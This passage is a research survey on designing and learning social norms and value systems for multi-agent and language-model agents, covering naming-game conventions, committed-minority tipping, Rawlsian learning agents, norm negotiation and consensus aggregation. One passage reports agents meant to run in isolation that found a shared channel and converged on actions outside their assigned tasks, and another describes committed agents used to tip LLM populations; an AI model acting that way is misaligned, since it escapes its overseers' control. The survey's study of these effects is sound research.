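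The method allows agents that reason, so a designer could let each agent compare the cost of paying a tax with the cost of evading it before every round. The search would then probably avoid taxes that nobody pays. But the designer would also have to decide how much agents know about the detection rate, how they feel about risk, and whether they copy their neighbours, and each assumption could lead to different norms. As a precaution, the designer could rerun the search under several models of behaviour and prefer norms that do fairly well under all of them. Each rerun repeats a computation that is already large, because even a few norms can have many parameters.

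### Language models as simulated citizens

Language models can also play the citizens in a simulation, without a programmer writing a rule for every decision. *LLM Economist* (2025) uses language-model agents with individual personas to test tax policy. Economists usually calculate an optimal tax from the elasticity of income, which is how strongly people's earnings respond to tax rates. *LLM Economist* argues that this elasticity shifts when the rates change, so the planner has to keep recalculating the best rate. Montes and Sierra's model cannot show this effect because its taxpayers' behaviour is fixed.

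*TaxAgent* (2025) uses a language model to design the taxes in a simulated economy. It reports that the model's taxes produced the best social outcome of the four systems compared, including one based on the economist Emmanuel Saez's theory of optimal taxation, with more equality and little loss of productivity. This is evidence that a language model can find good taxes for that simulated economy. Whether the same taxes would work in a real one depends on whether the simulated people respond to taxes as real people do, which a comparison within one simulation cannot establish. A stronger test would be to simulate a past tax reform and compare the agents' responses with what taxpayers did. The reform should be obscure, because a model trained on accounts of its results could repeat them without being able to predict the effects of a new tax.

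The amount of computation required is a further obstacle to combining such agents with the search of Montes and Sierra. One generation of their search tests 100 norm systems, each in 500 runs of ten rounds with 200 agents, or 100 million agent-turns in total. This is easy when agents follow fixed rules, but hardly practical if each turn requires a call to a language model. A designer could use the simple agents to find a few promising norm systems and then test only those with language models, though the first step might discard norms that work well only when people adapt to them.

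## Norms that emerge among agents guided by values

The methods so far rely on a designer who lists the candidate norms or sets their parameters, but many norms have no designer. People in a crowded passage soon keep to one side, because each gets through faster by doing what the others do. This habit becomes a norm once people expect it of strangers and some glare at anyone who walks on the wrong side.

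*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2024) defines a behaviour as a condition and an action, and a norm as a behaviour that a society has adopted. This definition of a behaviour is the pair ⟨φ, θ(a)⟩ of Serramia and colleagues without the operator θ. If every agent in the public civility game cleans up garbage, an observer cannot tell from this alone whether the agents have a duty to do so or just like clean streets. Sanctions help distinguish the two, since people punish a breach of duty but rarely punish an unusual preference.

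### The naming game

The standard model of this process is the naming game, in which agents have to agree on a name for something. Each agent keeps a list of names, and in the simplest version every interaction follows the same steps:

1. The program draws a speaker and a hearer at random.
2. The speaker picks a name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
3. If the hearer also has that name, both agents delete all their other names.
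4. If the hearer does not have it, the hearer adds it to its list.

Suppose the speaker has "left" and "right" and the hearer has only "right". If the speaker picks "right", it deletes "left". If it picks "left", the hearer ends up with both names. The agents' lists of names grow at first, but each success shortens them, and eventually all agents have the same single name. Each agent sees only its own encounters, and chance determines which name they all end up with.

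Researchers usually say that a norm has emerged once 90% of the population follows it, a threshold that Woodgate and colleagues take from 1995 work by James Kittock. Some recent studies require 95% or 98%. The choice of threshold matters less in a small group, because even 90% of four agents means all four.

In the naming game, every name is equally good, so agents' values don't affect which one they adopt. In other settings, values can affect which norm emerges through how agents decide, the rewards they learn from, or open bargaining over the rule.

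### Elessar: considering other people's values before acting

In *Elessar*, Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2020) design phone assistants that decide how widely to share their user's location. Sharing it also reveals where the user's companions are, so the assistant has to consider other people too. In their example, a student has promised to keep his mother informed, and his uncle forbids him to publish the uncle's whereabouts. An assistant normally follows norms like these, but it may break one that conflicts with another norm or with its users' values.

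The assistant ranks its options with VIKOR, an existing method for decisions with several criteria. Each value of each person is a separate criterion v with a weight w. For option a, the loss on v is the distance from the best available utility, f*, as a share of the range between the best and the worst, f⁻:

$$d_v(a)=w_v\,\frac{f_v^{*}-f_v(a)}{f_v^{*}-f_v^{-}},\qquad S_a=\sum_v d_v(a),\qquad R_a=\max_v d_v(a)$$

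If all options are equally good for v, the loss is 0. S is the total loss and R is the largest single loss. The method rescales both so that the best option gets 0 and the worst gets 1. It then combines them into a score Q, with weight k on S and 1 − k on R. The method selects the option with the lowest Q, although the assistant may choose freely among options that are nearly tied.

When Frank meets Harold in Times Square, Frank's pleasure and recognition have a weight of 2, Harold's privacy has a weight of 4, and everything else has a weight of 1.

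| Share location with | Total loss S | Largest loss R | Q with k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Grace only | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

Sharing with everyone has the lowest total loss, but nearly all of that loss is to Harold's privacy. The assistant therefore shares only with Grace, as it would for any k below 0.75.

Ajmeri and colleagues describe R as the worst individual regret and connect it to Rawls's maximin principle, which is to make the worst-off person as well off as possible. However, R is the largest loss on a single value, which may differ from the largest total loss to one person. If the assistant chooses to share only with Grace, Frank loses 2 on pleasure, 2 on recognition and 1 on security, for a total of 5, and Harold loses nothing. If it chooses to share with everyone, Harold loses 4 and Frank loses 0.5. The assistant chose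 to share only with Grace, but a rule that minimised the largest total loss to any person would reject that option.

To test the method, Ajmeri and colleagues asked 58 university students about their attitudes to privacy and how they would share their location in eight situations, such as studying in a library or being stuck in a hurricane. They used the answers to create 580 simulated users and compared four strategies over 2,000 steps.

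| Strategy | Average experience | Worst experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Follow the phone's owner | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Most restrictive policy | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Majority vote | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

Fairness here is 1 divided by the gap between the best-off and worst-off users. Elessar's main advantage is in the worst experience, since its average experience is only about 2% higher than with a majority vote. In a society where most users cared little about privacy, the majority vote had a slightly higher average (1.387 against 1.383), but its worst experience was still lower than Elessar's. The most restrictive policy did worst on all three measures, perhaps because hiding a location can also harm users, such as someone in a hurricane who wants to be found.

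These results depend on utility tables that the researchers wrote, and the simulation uses the same tables to guide the assistants and to score them. The results show that the method balances the given numbers well, but not that real users would feel fairly treated. No norm emerges in the simulation, because the assistants do not learn. Ajmeri and colleagues leave open how norms would emerge among them.

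### Agents that learn to help the worst-off

Woodgate and colleagues add learning. They worry that self-interested agents will settle on norms that exploit some of their members, and that agents who learn by copying existing practice will copy the exploitation too. Because what agents do doesn't prove what they ought to do, they give each agent a standard, maximin, that doesn't come from observed behaviour.

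Their system, RAWL·E, has four agents that forage for berries on a grid. An agent can eat a berry or throw it to another agent. In one scenario each agent has its own allotment, and some allotments grow more berries than others. An agent's well-being is roughly the number of days it can survive on its current health and berries. After every action, the agent compares the lowest well-being in the group before and after, and adds a sanction to its own reward:

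$$F=\begin{cases}+\xi & \text{if the lowest well-being rose}\\ 0 & \text{if it stayed the same}\\ -\xi & \text{if it fell}\end{cases}$$

Woodgate and colleagues compare this to feeling happy about helping someone or guilty about not helping. In the experiments, ξ is 0.4, and an agent also gets −0.4 if it could have helped the worst-off agent but didn't.

The control group are ordinary learning agents, which get a reward of 1.0 for eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing one. The Rawlsian agents get only 0.8 for eating, so that the sanctions don't simply increase their total reward. They get 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for throwing a berry that helps the worst-off agent. Ordinary agents therefore get more immediate reward for eating, while Rawlsian agents get more for helping.

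Each agent also keeps a record of its behaviours and periodically drops the least fit. The fitness of a behaviour ζ is

$$\tau(\zeta)=num\cdot r'\cdot\lambda^{\eta}$$

where num is how often the agent has used it, r′ is the reward including the sanction, λ is a decay rate and η is the behaviour's age. The society records a behaviour as a norm when 90% of the agents share it. One norm that emerged was to throw a berry if one has high health and a medium supply of berries and a neighbour's well-being is low.

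The results for the allotments come from 2,000 runs of up to 50 steps.

| Measure | Ordinary agents | Rawlsian agents |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (Gini index) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Fewest berries eaten by one agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Length of a run | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The two differences in berries eaten are not statistically significant, and the difference in length is significant but tiny. The agents were rewarded for raising the lowest well-being, so it is unsurprising that they raised it. The increase in total well-being is more interesting, because it means that the group became more equal without losing well-being overall.

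The experiment provides better evidence about rewards than about norms. In the published algorithm, the recorded norms don't affect which actions agents choose, and no agent punishes another for breaking a norm, so removing the record would presumably leave the results unchanged. The method also requires every agent to observe everyone's well-being, which is easy with four agents on a grid but much harder in a town.

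Whoever picks maximin takes on part of the designer's role. Woodgate (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, acknowledges that people can reasonably disagree about moral principles, and that building one doctrine into AI may impose it on people who reject it. She reports that, again in a berry-harvesting simulation, agents combining several principles formed fairer and more sustainable societies than agents with only one. Even with several principles, someone has to decide which ones to combine and how.

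### Nova: negotiating a norm

The parties can also negotiate the rule openly. In *Nova* (Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues, 2021), a norm is closer to a contract clause than to a convention. It specifies who is accountable to whom, for what and under what condition, and it can be a commitment, a prohibition or an authorisation. For example, a hospital may authorise a government agency to access a patient's records if the patient is involved in a national security case. An authorisation is stronger than a permission, because the hospital breaks the norm if the agency then cannot get access.

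Each party answers an offer by revising it, and can change whom the norm covers, change the condition or the action, or turn one type of norm into another. To score a revision, the program adds the weights of the values it serves better and subtracts the weights of those it serves worse. If the hospital gives privacy a weight of 0.7 and national security 0.3, replacing "the agency" with "one officer of the agency" scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, because it serves privacy better and national security worse. The program adds up these scores along the best path of revisions from the starting offer. It opens with a demanding offer and concedes as the deadline approaches. Among equally good offers, it picks the one most similar to the other side's last offer.

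This scoring is weak because it counts the steps, not their size. If someone added "a department of the agency" as a level between the agency and the officer, the hospital could narrow the norm in two steps and score 0.8 for the same final rule.

Aydoğan and colleagues had 16 computer science students negotiate for the government agency, while a program represented the hospital. Seven students had the demanding goal of access without restrictions, and nine had a more modest goal. The baseline program conceded one step at a time regardless of the deadline.

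In the demanding setting, Nova achieved an average joint score of 0.50 and needed 8.71 rounds, compared with 0.28 and 11 rounds for the baseline. In the modest setting, it scored 0.50 and needed 8.56 rounds, compared with 0.33 and 9.78. None of these differences was significant at the 95% level, so they don't establish that Nova reaches better agreements faster. The students' opinions are better evidence for Nova, at least in the modest setting, where they rated their agreements with it at 7.78 out of 10, compared with 4.56 for the baseline, and found it significantly more collaborative and easier to understand. In the demanding setting, no difference in their ratings was significant.

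Unlike the selection methods, Nova can produce a norm that nobody listed beforehand. But only the parties that take part shape it. The patients whose records are at stake do not take part, so the hospital decides how much their privacy counts.

### Conventions among language models

Language-model agents can now form conventions without a programmed rule for choosing. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 copies of a model play a version of the naming game. In each interaction, two agents each picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent saw its own last five interactions, and its prompt did not mention that it belonged to a population.

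Populations of all four models converged on a single letter, and three of the four did so within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also converged. In early interactions, Llama 3.1 agents repeated a letter after 99.4% of successes and switched after 97.3% of failures, which is close to the rule in the theoretical model.

In the theoretical model, every letter is equally likely to win, but among the agents some letters won far more often than others. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory showed no significant preference, choosing M 50.8% of the time, but by the third interaction they chose it 56.3% of the time. This seems to be because the agents did not treat mirror-image histories alike. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time, but with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the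 time. Repeated interactions amplified this difference until most populations settled on M.

Testing agents individually would not have revealed this bias, because it appears only after agents have interacted with one another. Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers should test alignment in groups as well as in individual models. A shared preference for one letter is harmless, but the same process could lead agents to favour one way of treating customers or sharing data.

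Critics objected that the models might only be reproducing what they had read about the naming game, and that repeating a successful name is trivial. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends the update rule as part of an established experiment and points to the collective bias and the effects of committed minorities. The first objection is somewhat convincing as an explanation of the convergence, since text about the game would also describe how players come to agree on a name. It is less convincing for the bias, because such text gives no reason to prefer M to Q.

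### What a small committed group can do

A convention can also change because a few agents refuse to follow it. Suppose a share p of a large population always uses a new name, and every other agent does what most of its last three partners did. If a fraction q of all choices are now the new name, an ordinary agent sees it at least twice in three meetings with probability 3q² − 2q³. The new fraction is then

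$$q' = p+(1-p)(3q^2-2q^3)$$

When 10% of agents are committed, the new name stops spreading once it accounts for one choice in six. If the committed share, p, exceeds 1/9, or about 11%, the new name takes over. This threshold, called the critical mass, ranges from 10% to 40% in published theoretical models and was 25% in a controlled experiment with people.

In this simple model the threshold is the same whichever name came first, but Ashery and colleagues found that for language models it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which convention was in place. In one case the population abandoned the weaker convention without any committed agents.

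Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, examined this in more detail with four open models. They replaced the copying rule with the probabilities that follow from how a language model responds to each possible memory. If x_k is the share of agents in memory state k, a steady state satisfies

$$x_k=\sum_{i,j} x_i x_j P_k(i,j)+p\sum_i x_i Q_k(i)$$

The sums cover only uncommitted agents. P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent moves to state k after a meeting between agents in states i and j, and Q_k(i) is the probability of that move after meeting a committed agent. For one pair of conventions in a DeepSeek population, committed agents making up 3% of the population were enough to replace the first convention with the second, while the reverse change took more than 63%. A convention may therefore resist one alternative but give way to another, so passing one stress test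 doesn't show that it is stable against other alternatives.

These figures call for some caution because all eight models in the two studies date from January 2025 or earlier, and each population consisted of copies of one model that met at random. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites evidence that critical mass also depends on how groups meet, and warns that language models are still unreliable stand-ins for people in social simulations. All the conventions also offered the same reward. A small group might find it much harder to impose a norm that makes everyone else worse off.

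### Letting norms emerge or choosing them

When agents consider values, norm emergence largely loses its apparent advantage of needing far less information than norm selection. An agent in the naming game needs only its last few encounters, while a designer selecting norms needs the candidate norms, their conflicts, their effects on each value and a value system for the society. But Elessar's assistants need the utilities of everyone present for every option, and the Rawlsian agents need to know how well everyone is doing.

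Emergent norms adapt quickly before a population has settled on a convention, but poorly afterwards. The population then normally keeps its convention indefinitely unless something disturbs it, even if people's values change. A designer can enter the new values and rerun the solver in minutes if the other inputs are ready. However, people may ignore the resulting norm, whereas a norm that emerged has followers by definition.

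Unlike emergence, the solver guarantees the highest-scoring sound norm system for its inputs. Norms that emerge may conflict with each other, and some may be norms that nobody wanted. Flint and colleagues mention agents that were meant to run in isolation but discovered a shared channel, developed conventions for using it within hours, and within days converged on a course of action outside their assigned tasks. Designers also make mistakes, and their mistakes can bind everyone at once, but a council can repeal a bad rule. A bad convention is harder to end because the first agent to abandon it is worse off.

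The fact that nobody imposed a norm does little to make it more legitimate when agents follow it only because others do, since they would have followed the opposite norm for the same reason. The norm may also have spread because of a small committed group that answers to no one. An elected council at least has to defend its choices, although its rules may fit daily life worse than those people work out for themselves.

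Letting norms emerge is better when the options are about equally good and agents mainly need to coordinate, as in choosing which side of a passage to use, since nobody has to collect value scores. The case for having a designer select norms is stronger when a norm harms people who have little influence on how it develops, because the designer can protect them from the start with a hard constraint.

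### Combining the two

A designer can combine the two approaches by letting norms emerge and then treating them as candidates. Agents have already shown they can follow these norms, and the designer can rank them with the value alignment score from the section on weighted optimisation. However, that score depends on the norm's operator and on how good or bad it is to skip the action. The designer still has to supply both, because neither can be inferred from seeing agents throw berries to hungry neighbours.

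A designer can also influence how norms emerge. RAWL·E does this with rewards, which leave agents free to find their own way of helping. A designer could also add committed agents that promote a better norm. Flint and colleagues note that the mechanism behind an attack could also move a population towards a safer convention. A few committed agents could be enough if the better norm is easy to adopt, but it might take a majority if it is not. Adding them is also hard to distinguish from manipulation unless the designer announces it.

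A norm may be very hard to change once 90% of agents follow it, so it is better for a designer to score the competing behaviours while the population is still undecided. The critical mass needed to overturn a norm also depends on the underlying model. If operators replace the models in a population, a norm that was secure may become easy to overturn, so the designer has to test it again.

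## Estimating each person's value system

Liscio and colleagues set out three stages: identifying the relevant values, estimating each person's value system, and combining the estimated systems. The context-specific lists described earlier belong to the first stage. The first two stages use people's choices and the reasons they give for them as evidence.

Errors in one stage carry over into the next. If a value is not on the list, nobody can rank it, and it will be missing from the consensus. The three stages also don't include learning how well each option fits each value, which *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* treats as a separate task.

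### Six energy policies in Súdwest-Fryslân

In April and May 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked people what they found important for future decisions on energy policy. It used a Participatory Value Evaluation, an online exercise in which each participant divides a fixed number of points among policy options. The organisers had developed six options with 45 citizens, and 1,376 participants had 100 points each to distribute. They could also explain in writing why they gave points to an option, and 876 of them did so for at least one choice, giving 3,229 explanations in all. Later work on combining value systems uses data from these 876 participants.

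Four annotators marked the values in the explanations and agreed on a list of 18. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) kept the five values with at least 250 mentions. The table shows the average points for each option and how many explanations mentioned each value.

| Option | Points | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
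|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Municipality takes the lead | 29.05 | 90 | 50 | 349 | 80 | 35 |
| Inhabitants do it themselves | 21.72 | 85 | 29 | 40 | 131 | 305 |
| Market decides | 9.39 | 102 | 11 | 42 | 35 | 7 |
| Large-scale generation in a few places | 15.01 | 85 | 269 | 13 | 17 | 8 |
| Energy storage | 12.96 | 89 | 27 | 11 | 13 | 20 |
| Become a major energy supplier | 4.71 | 58 | 47 | 3 | 31 | 16 |

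The simplest way to estimate a ranking uses only the points. Liscio and colleagues count a value as relevant to an option if at least 20 explanations connect the two. A value's score for a participant is then the sum of the points that the participant gave to the relevant options:

$$U(v)=\sum_{o} VO(v,o)\cdot c_o$$

Here c_o is the number of points a person gives option o, and VO(v, o) is 1 if value v is relevant to that option and 0 otherwise. For example, someone who gives the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points gets a score of 100 for cost-effectiveness, 80 for cooperation, 70 for nature, 60 for leadership and 30 for self-determination.

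A serious weakness of this method is that cost-effectiveness comes first, or ties for first, for every participant, because it is relevant to all six options. All five values are relevant to the first two options, which received more than half of the points. A resident who gives every point to the municipality option and one who gives every point to the option where inhabitants do it themselves get the same result, a five-way tie. The counts in the table show that people usually chose these two options for very different reasons, but a cutoff of 20 mentions hides the difference.

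### When points and explanations disagree

The written explanations can correct this. Liscio and colleagues follow the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. If people choose by weighing their values, the values should appear in their explanations, so the explanations take precedence when the two conflict. The researchers compared the ranking from points with four alternatives:

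- **Explanations only:** rank the values by how often the participant mentions them.
- **Tie-breaking:** start from the points, and put a mentioned value above an unmentioned one if they tie.
- **Explanations over choices:** if an explanation mentions a value that ranks below an unmentioned one, treat the unmentioned value as irrelevant to that option for this participant, and recalculate the scores.
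- **Comparing explanations:** if a participant justifies one option by leadership and another by self-determination, stop counting each value towards the option that the other one justified.

They also applied the last three in sequence, starting with the comparison of explanations and ending with tie-breaking.

Suppose a participant gives 60 points to the municipality and 40 to large-scale generation, and explains only the first choice, saying that someone has to take charge. From the points alone, cost-effectiveness and nature score 100, and the other three values score 60. The participant mentioned leadership but not cost-effectiveness or nature, so the combined method stops counting those two values towards the municipality option. Their scores fall to 40, which leaves the other three tied at 60, and tie-breaking puts leadership first.

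That part of the correction is sensible. However, cooperation and self-determination now tie for second place, above nature. The participant mentioned neither, and gave 40 points to an option that people mostly chose for the sake of nature. The method removed only the unmentioned values that had ranked above leadership and kept those that had tied with it. The top of such a ranking may be more reliable than the rest.

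### How well the rankings match human judges

To test the methods, the researchers chose pairs of values on which the methods disagreed. They asked two evaluators who knew the survey to judge from each participant's points and explanations which value mattered more to that person. The evaluators could also answer that the values were equal or that they did not know. When both gave the same answer, the combined method matched it 2.64 times as often as the ranking from points alone. Using explanations alone did nearly as well as the combined method, while comparing explanations did slightly worse than using points alone.

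This is reasonable evidence that the explanations contain information that the points miss, but the size of the improvement is less informative. The baseline puts cost-effectiveness first for everyone, so it is easy to beat. The evaluators also read the explanations, which favours methods that rely on them. They agreed with each other on only 122 of the 269 comparisons that both answered, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.247. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that the best test would be to ask the participants themselves, which nobody did.

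The choice of method also changes the whole group's apparent priorities. Leadership has the lowest average rank when researchers use only points and the highest when they use only explanations. The combined method ranks cost-effectiveness and nature at the top and leadership near the bottom. The bottom three values in that ranking do not differ significantly.

With more participants, software would have to find the values in the text. Liscio and colleagues trained a Dutch language model to do this. It achieved an F1 score of 0.64, where 1 means that it finds every value and adds no false ones. The resulting rankings differed from those based on human annotation by an average of 1.88, on a measure that counts reversing one pair of values as 2 and breaking a tie as 1. That is equivalent to reversing about one pair out of ten. The model had trained on the same explanations, so it would probably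 make more errors on new ones.

By comparison, the average distance between a participant's ranking from points and their ranking from explanations was 8, so in this survey, deciding which evidence to trust mattered much more than the model's mistakes.

Liscio and colleagues also propose asking participants to check the software's reading of their explanations, starting with those whose points and explanations disagree most. In a simulation that used the existing annotations as answers, this order worked no better than picking participants at random. It tended to favor people who had written little, because their explanations left many values tied and so differed greatly from their points. The software came close to its best performance after training on about 30% of the explanations, however they were selected.

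### Learning meanings, weights and groups together

The Frisian study produced a separate ranking for each participant. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Andrés Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead look for a few groups of people with similar priorities. They assume that everyone in a society means roughly the same thing by each value but that groups weight the values differently. Their algorithm learns the meanings, the weights and who belongs to each group from comparisons between pairs of options.

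It needs two kinds of comparison from each person: which option is better under each value, and which one the person prefers overall. A neural network gives option e a score A_v(e) under value v. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into the probability that e fits the value better than e′:

$$p(e,e')=\frac{\exp A_v(e)}{\exp A_v(e)+\exp A_v(e')}$$

An option's overall score for a group is the usual weighted sum, with the group's own weights. Three measures determine how good a solution is:

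- **Coherence:** how often the value scores agree with people's comparisons under each value.
- **Representativeness:** how often a group's weights reproduce its members' overall choices.
- **Conciseness:** how often the two most similar groups disagree about which option is better.

The algorithm maximises coherence first. Among solutions with the highest coherence, it looks for the highest value of

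$$\frac{\text{conciseness}}{1-\text{representativeness}}$$

This rewards groups that fit their members well and penalises groups that are nearly duplicates.

The algorithm cannot fix the value scores first and then find the weights. Suppose a traveller ranks three routes A, C, B from fastest to slowest and B, C, A from most to least comfortable. Overall, she prefers A to B and B to C. Speed and comfort scores of (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0.3, 0.3) for C fit both rankings, and weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for comfort give totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which match her overall preferences. Scoring C at (0.3, 0.7) fits both rankings equally well, but then no weights reproduce her overall preferences, because placing A above B requires more weight on speed than on comfort, and placing B above C requires the opposite.

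The algorithm therefore alternates between assigning each person to the group whose weights best reproduce their choices and adjusting the weights and value scores to fit the new groups. Occasional random changes help it avoid getting stuck on a poor solution.

### Three groups of Swiss train travellers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on a Swiss survey in which 388 travellers each made nine choices between two train routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

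With a single group, the method reproduced 80.7% of choices and put almost all the weight on comfort. With three groups it reproduced 84.5%, and the two most similar groups disagreed on about 43% of comparisons. These are averages over ten runs:

| Travellers | Time | Cost | Comfort | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
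| 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

Business travellers made up 23% of the group that prioritised time, compared with 9% of the whole sample. People on shopping trips made up 16% of the group that prioritised cost, compared with 8% overall. The algorithm had no information about trip purpose, so this is some evidence that the groups are real, although the 16% represents only six of the 38 travellers in the cost group.

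The researchers partly decided the number of groups themselves, since the algorithm always used as many as they allowed. Two groups scored best on the objective, but the researchers chose three because two reproduced only 81.5% of choices, hardly more than a single group did.

The large weight on comfort is also hard to interpret. The researchers defined one route as more comfortable than another if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28% of cases where one route had fewer changes but the other had more frequent trains, this definition did not constrain the network's comfort scores, which could depend on all four features of the routes. The researchers suspect that the network used this freedom to fit the choices, so a high weight on "comfort" may partly reflect travel time or price.

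A network trained on the overall choices without regard to the values reproduced about 96% of those choices. Its scores no longer matched the meanings of the values, but its higher accuracy suggests that a weighted sum of three simple values leaves out much of what determined people's choices.

### From single choices to sequences of actions

The 2026 extension, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, applies the method to whole sequences of actions and learns how an agent should behave to serve each group's priorities. During learning, it generates new sequences for agents to compare, because scores that fit earlier examples may be wrong for behaviour those examples don't include.

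The tests used simulated agents in two small worlds. In one, 15 firefighters with five different value systems balanced professionalism against saving lives no matter what. In the other, 28 agents with 14 value systems balanced a car's progress, its safety and its passengers' comfort.

| Comparisons reproduced | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 method | 91.5% | 77.1% |
| Existing multi-objective method | 92.2% | 89.0% |
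| 2026 method | 96.8% | 90.8% |

These figures come from comparisons the researchers kept out of the initial training data. The new method found four or five groups of firefighters and four to six groups in the car world, so it merged many of the car world's 14 value systems. Its scores for comfort in the car world agreed with the agents' own comparisons only about 75% of the time. The simulated agents follow a weighted sum by design, so the results show that the algorithm can largely recover this structure where it exists, but they don't show that people's values have it.

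### Errors that carry over into aggregation

Combining many people's value systems partly cancels out errors that vary from person to person, but not errors that affect everyone in the same way. If software misses one resident's concern for nature and wrongly attributes it to another, the average barely changes. If researchers estimated rankings from the Frisian points alone, however, any sensible aggregation method would put cost-effectiveness first, and the unanimity behind that result would come entirely from the cutoff of 20 mentions.

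Inferring values from what people do instead of what they say does not avoid the problem, because different priorities can lead to the same choice. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Choices also reflect people's circumstances. The Swiss travellers who prioritised cost had incomes about 9% below average and were less likely to have a car available, so some of them may have chosen cheap trains because they had to. Anyone who builds a consensus from their choices could mistake a tight budget for a moral priority.

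Explanations have a different weakness, which is that people may not give their real reasons. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that people make moral judgements quickly and intuitively, then reason about them afterwards. A resident who simply dislikes wind turbines might write about wasting public money because it sounds more respectable. Liscio and colleagues reply that their aim is to support legitimate participation, not to model how individuals reach moral decisions. That is a fair reason to take people's public arguments seriously, but those arguments may still misrepresent their priorities.

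Restricting the Frisian data to people who explained a choice removes 500 of the 1,376 participants, and residents who never took part were already missing. If people who write explanations have different priorities from those who don't, a better aggregation method cannot correct for the difference. Reducing 18 values to five also removes the main concern of anyone who cared most about one of the other 13.

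The annotators also recorded a value only when it supported a choice, so the labels cannot show that a participant thought an option would harm a value. Norm selection needs this information for its negative promotion scores.

Finally, people may interpret the same value differently, as with mourning clothes or gun ownership. The Frisian category "nature and landscape" covers both protecting the environment and keeping the horizon clear. Someone who wants wind turbines to limit climate change and someone who opposes them because they spoil the view could both rank this category first.

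The learning approach could detect such differences, because people who mean different things by a value will compare options differently under it. But coherence is an average, so if 10% of people reversed every comparison under one value, coherence for that value could still be 90%, and the algorithm would apply the majority's meaning to everyone. The train study could not test for this, since the researchers derived the value comparisons from the features of the routes and used the same definitions for every traveller. The network reached perfect coherence by learning those definitions, which doesn't show that the travellers shared them. Asking the travellers would have meant 27 more questions for each person, one for each of the three values in each of the nine choices.

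## Combining many value systems into one consensus

Once researchers have estimated each person's value system, they can look for a single one that is as close as possible to all of them. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to do this, which Lera-Leri and colleagues extended and applied to new data in 2024. The decision-maker chooses a number, p, that controls how much a large disagreement with one person counts compared with small disagreements with many.

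### Measuring the distance to everyone

The method treats a value system as a list of numbers. Some give the importance of the values, either as positions in a ranking or as graded preferences between pairs of values, where 0.5 means indifference. The others give the interpretation of each value. Let T_i[j] be the j-th number for person i, and T_S[j] the matching number in a possible consensus. The distance between the consensus and the whole group is

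$$U_p=\left[\sum_{i} w_i\sum_{j}\left|T_i[j]-T_S[j]\right|^p\right]^{1/p}$$

Here w_i is the influence of person i, which is usually the same for everyone. The method looks for the consensus with the smallest U_p, once for the interpretations and once for importance. Together, the two results form a complete value system.

Suppose three people give one value weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and all have equal influence.

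| p | Consensus weight | Total distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 (the median) | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.47 (the mean) | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| ∞ | 0.55 (the midpoint) | 0.95 | 0.35 |

With p = 1 the answer is the median, because any step up from 0.3 brings the consensus closer to one person and takes it further from two. With p = 2 the formula squares the distances, so the gap to 0.9 matters more and the answer is the mean. As p grows, the largest distance dominates the sum. When p is infinite, the answer depends only on the two extremes, so the person in the middle could choose any weight between 0.2 and 0.9 without changing it.

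### Why ordinary solvers can handle it

Lera-Leri and colleagues prove that minimising U_p is an ℓp-regression problem, a standard problem in statistics:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \lVert Ax-b\rVert_p$$

In the example, x is the unknown consensus weight, A is a column of three ones, and b is the column (0.2, 0.3, 0.9). In general, A stacks one identity matrix per person and b stacks everyone's numbers, with each person's rows multiplied by w_i^{1/p}. For 34 European countries, two values, two actions, and separate scores for doing and skipping each action, A has 272 rows and 8 columns.

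Finding the consensus is a linear program when p = 1 or p = ∞. With p = 1, each person gets an extra variable that must be at least as large as their distance from the consensus, and the solver minimises the sum of these variables. With p = ∞, the solver minimises a single variable that must be at least as large as every person's distance. For p = 2, the consensus is the weighted mean. For other values of p, Lera-Leri and colleagues use a version of iteratively reweighted least squares that converges for any p. It computes a series of weighted averages, and when p is above 2, people far from the latest average get more weight in the next one.

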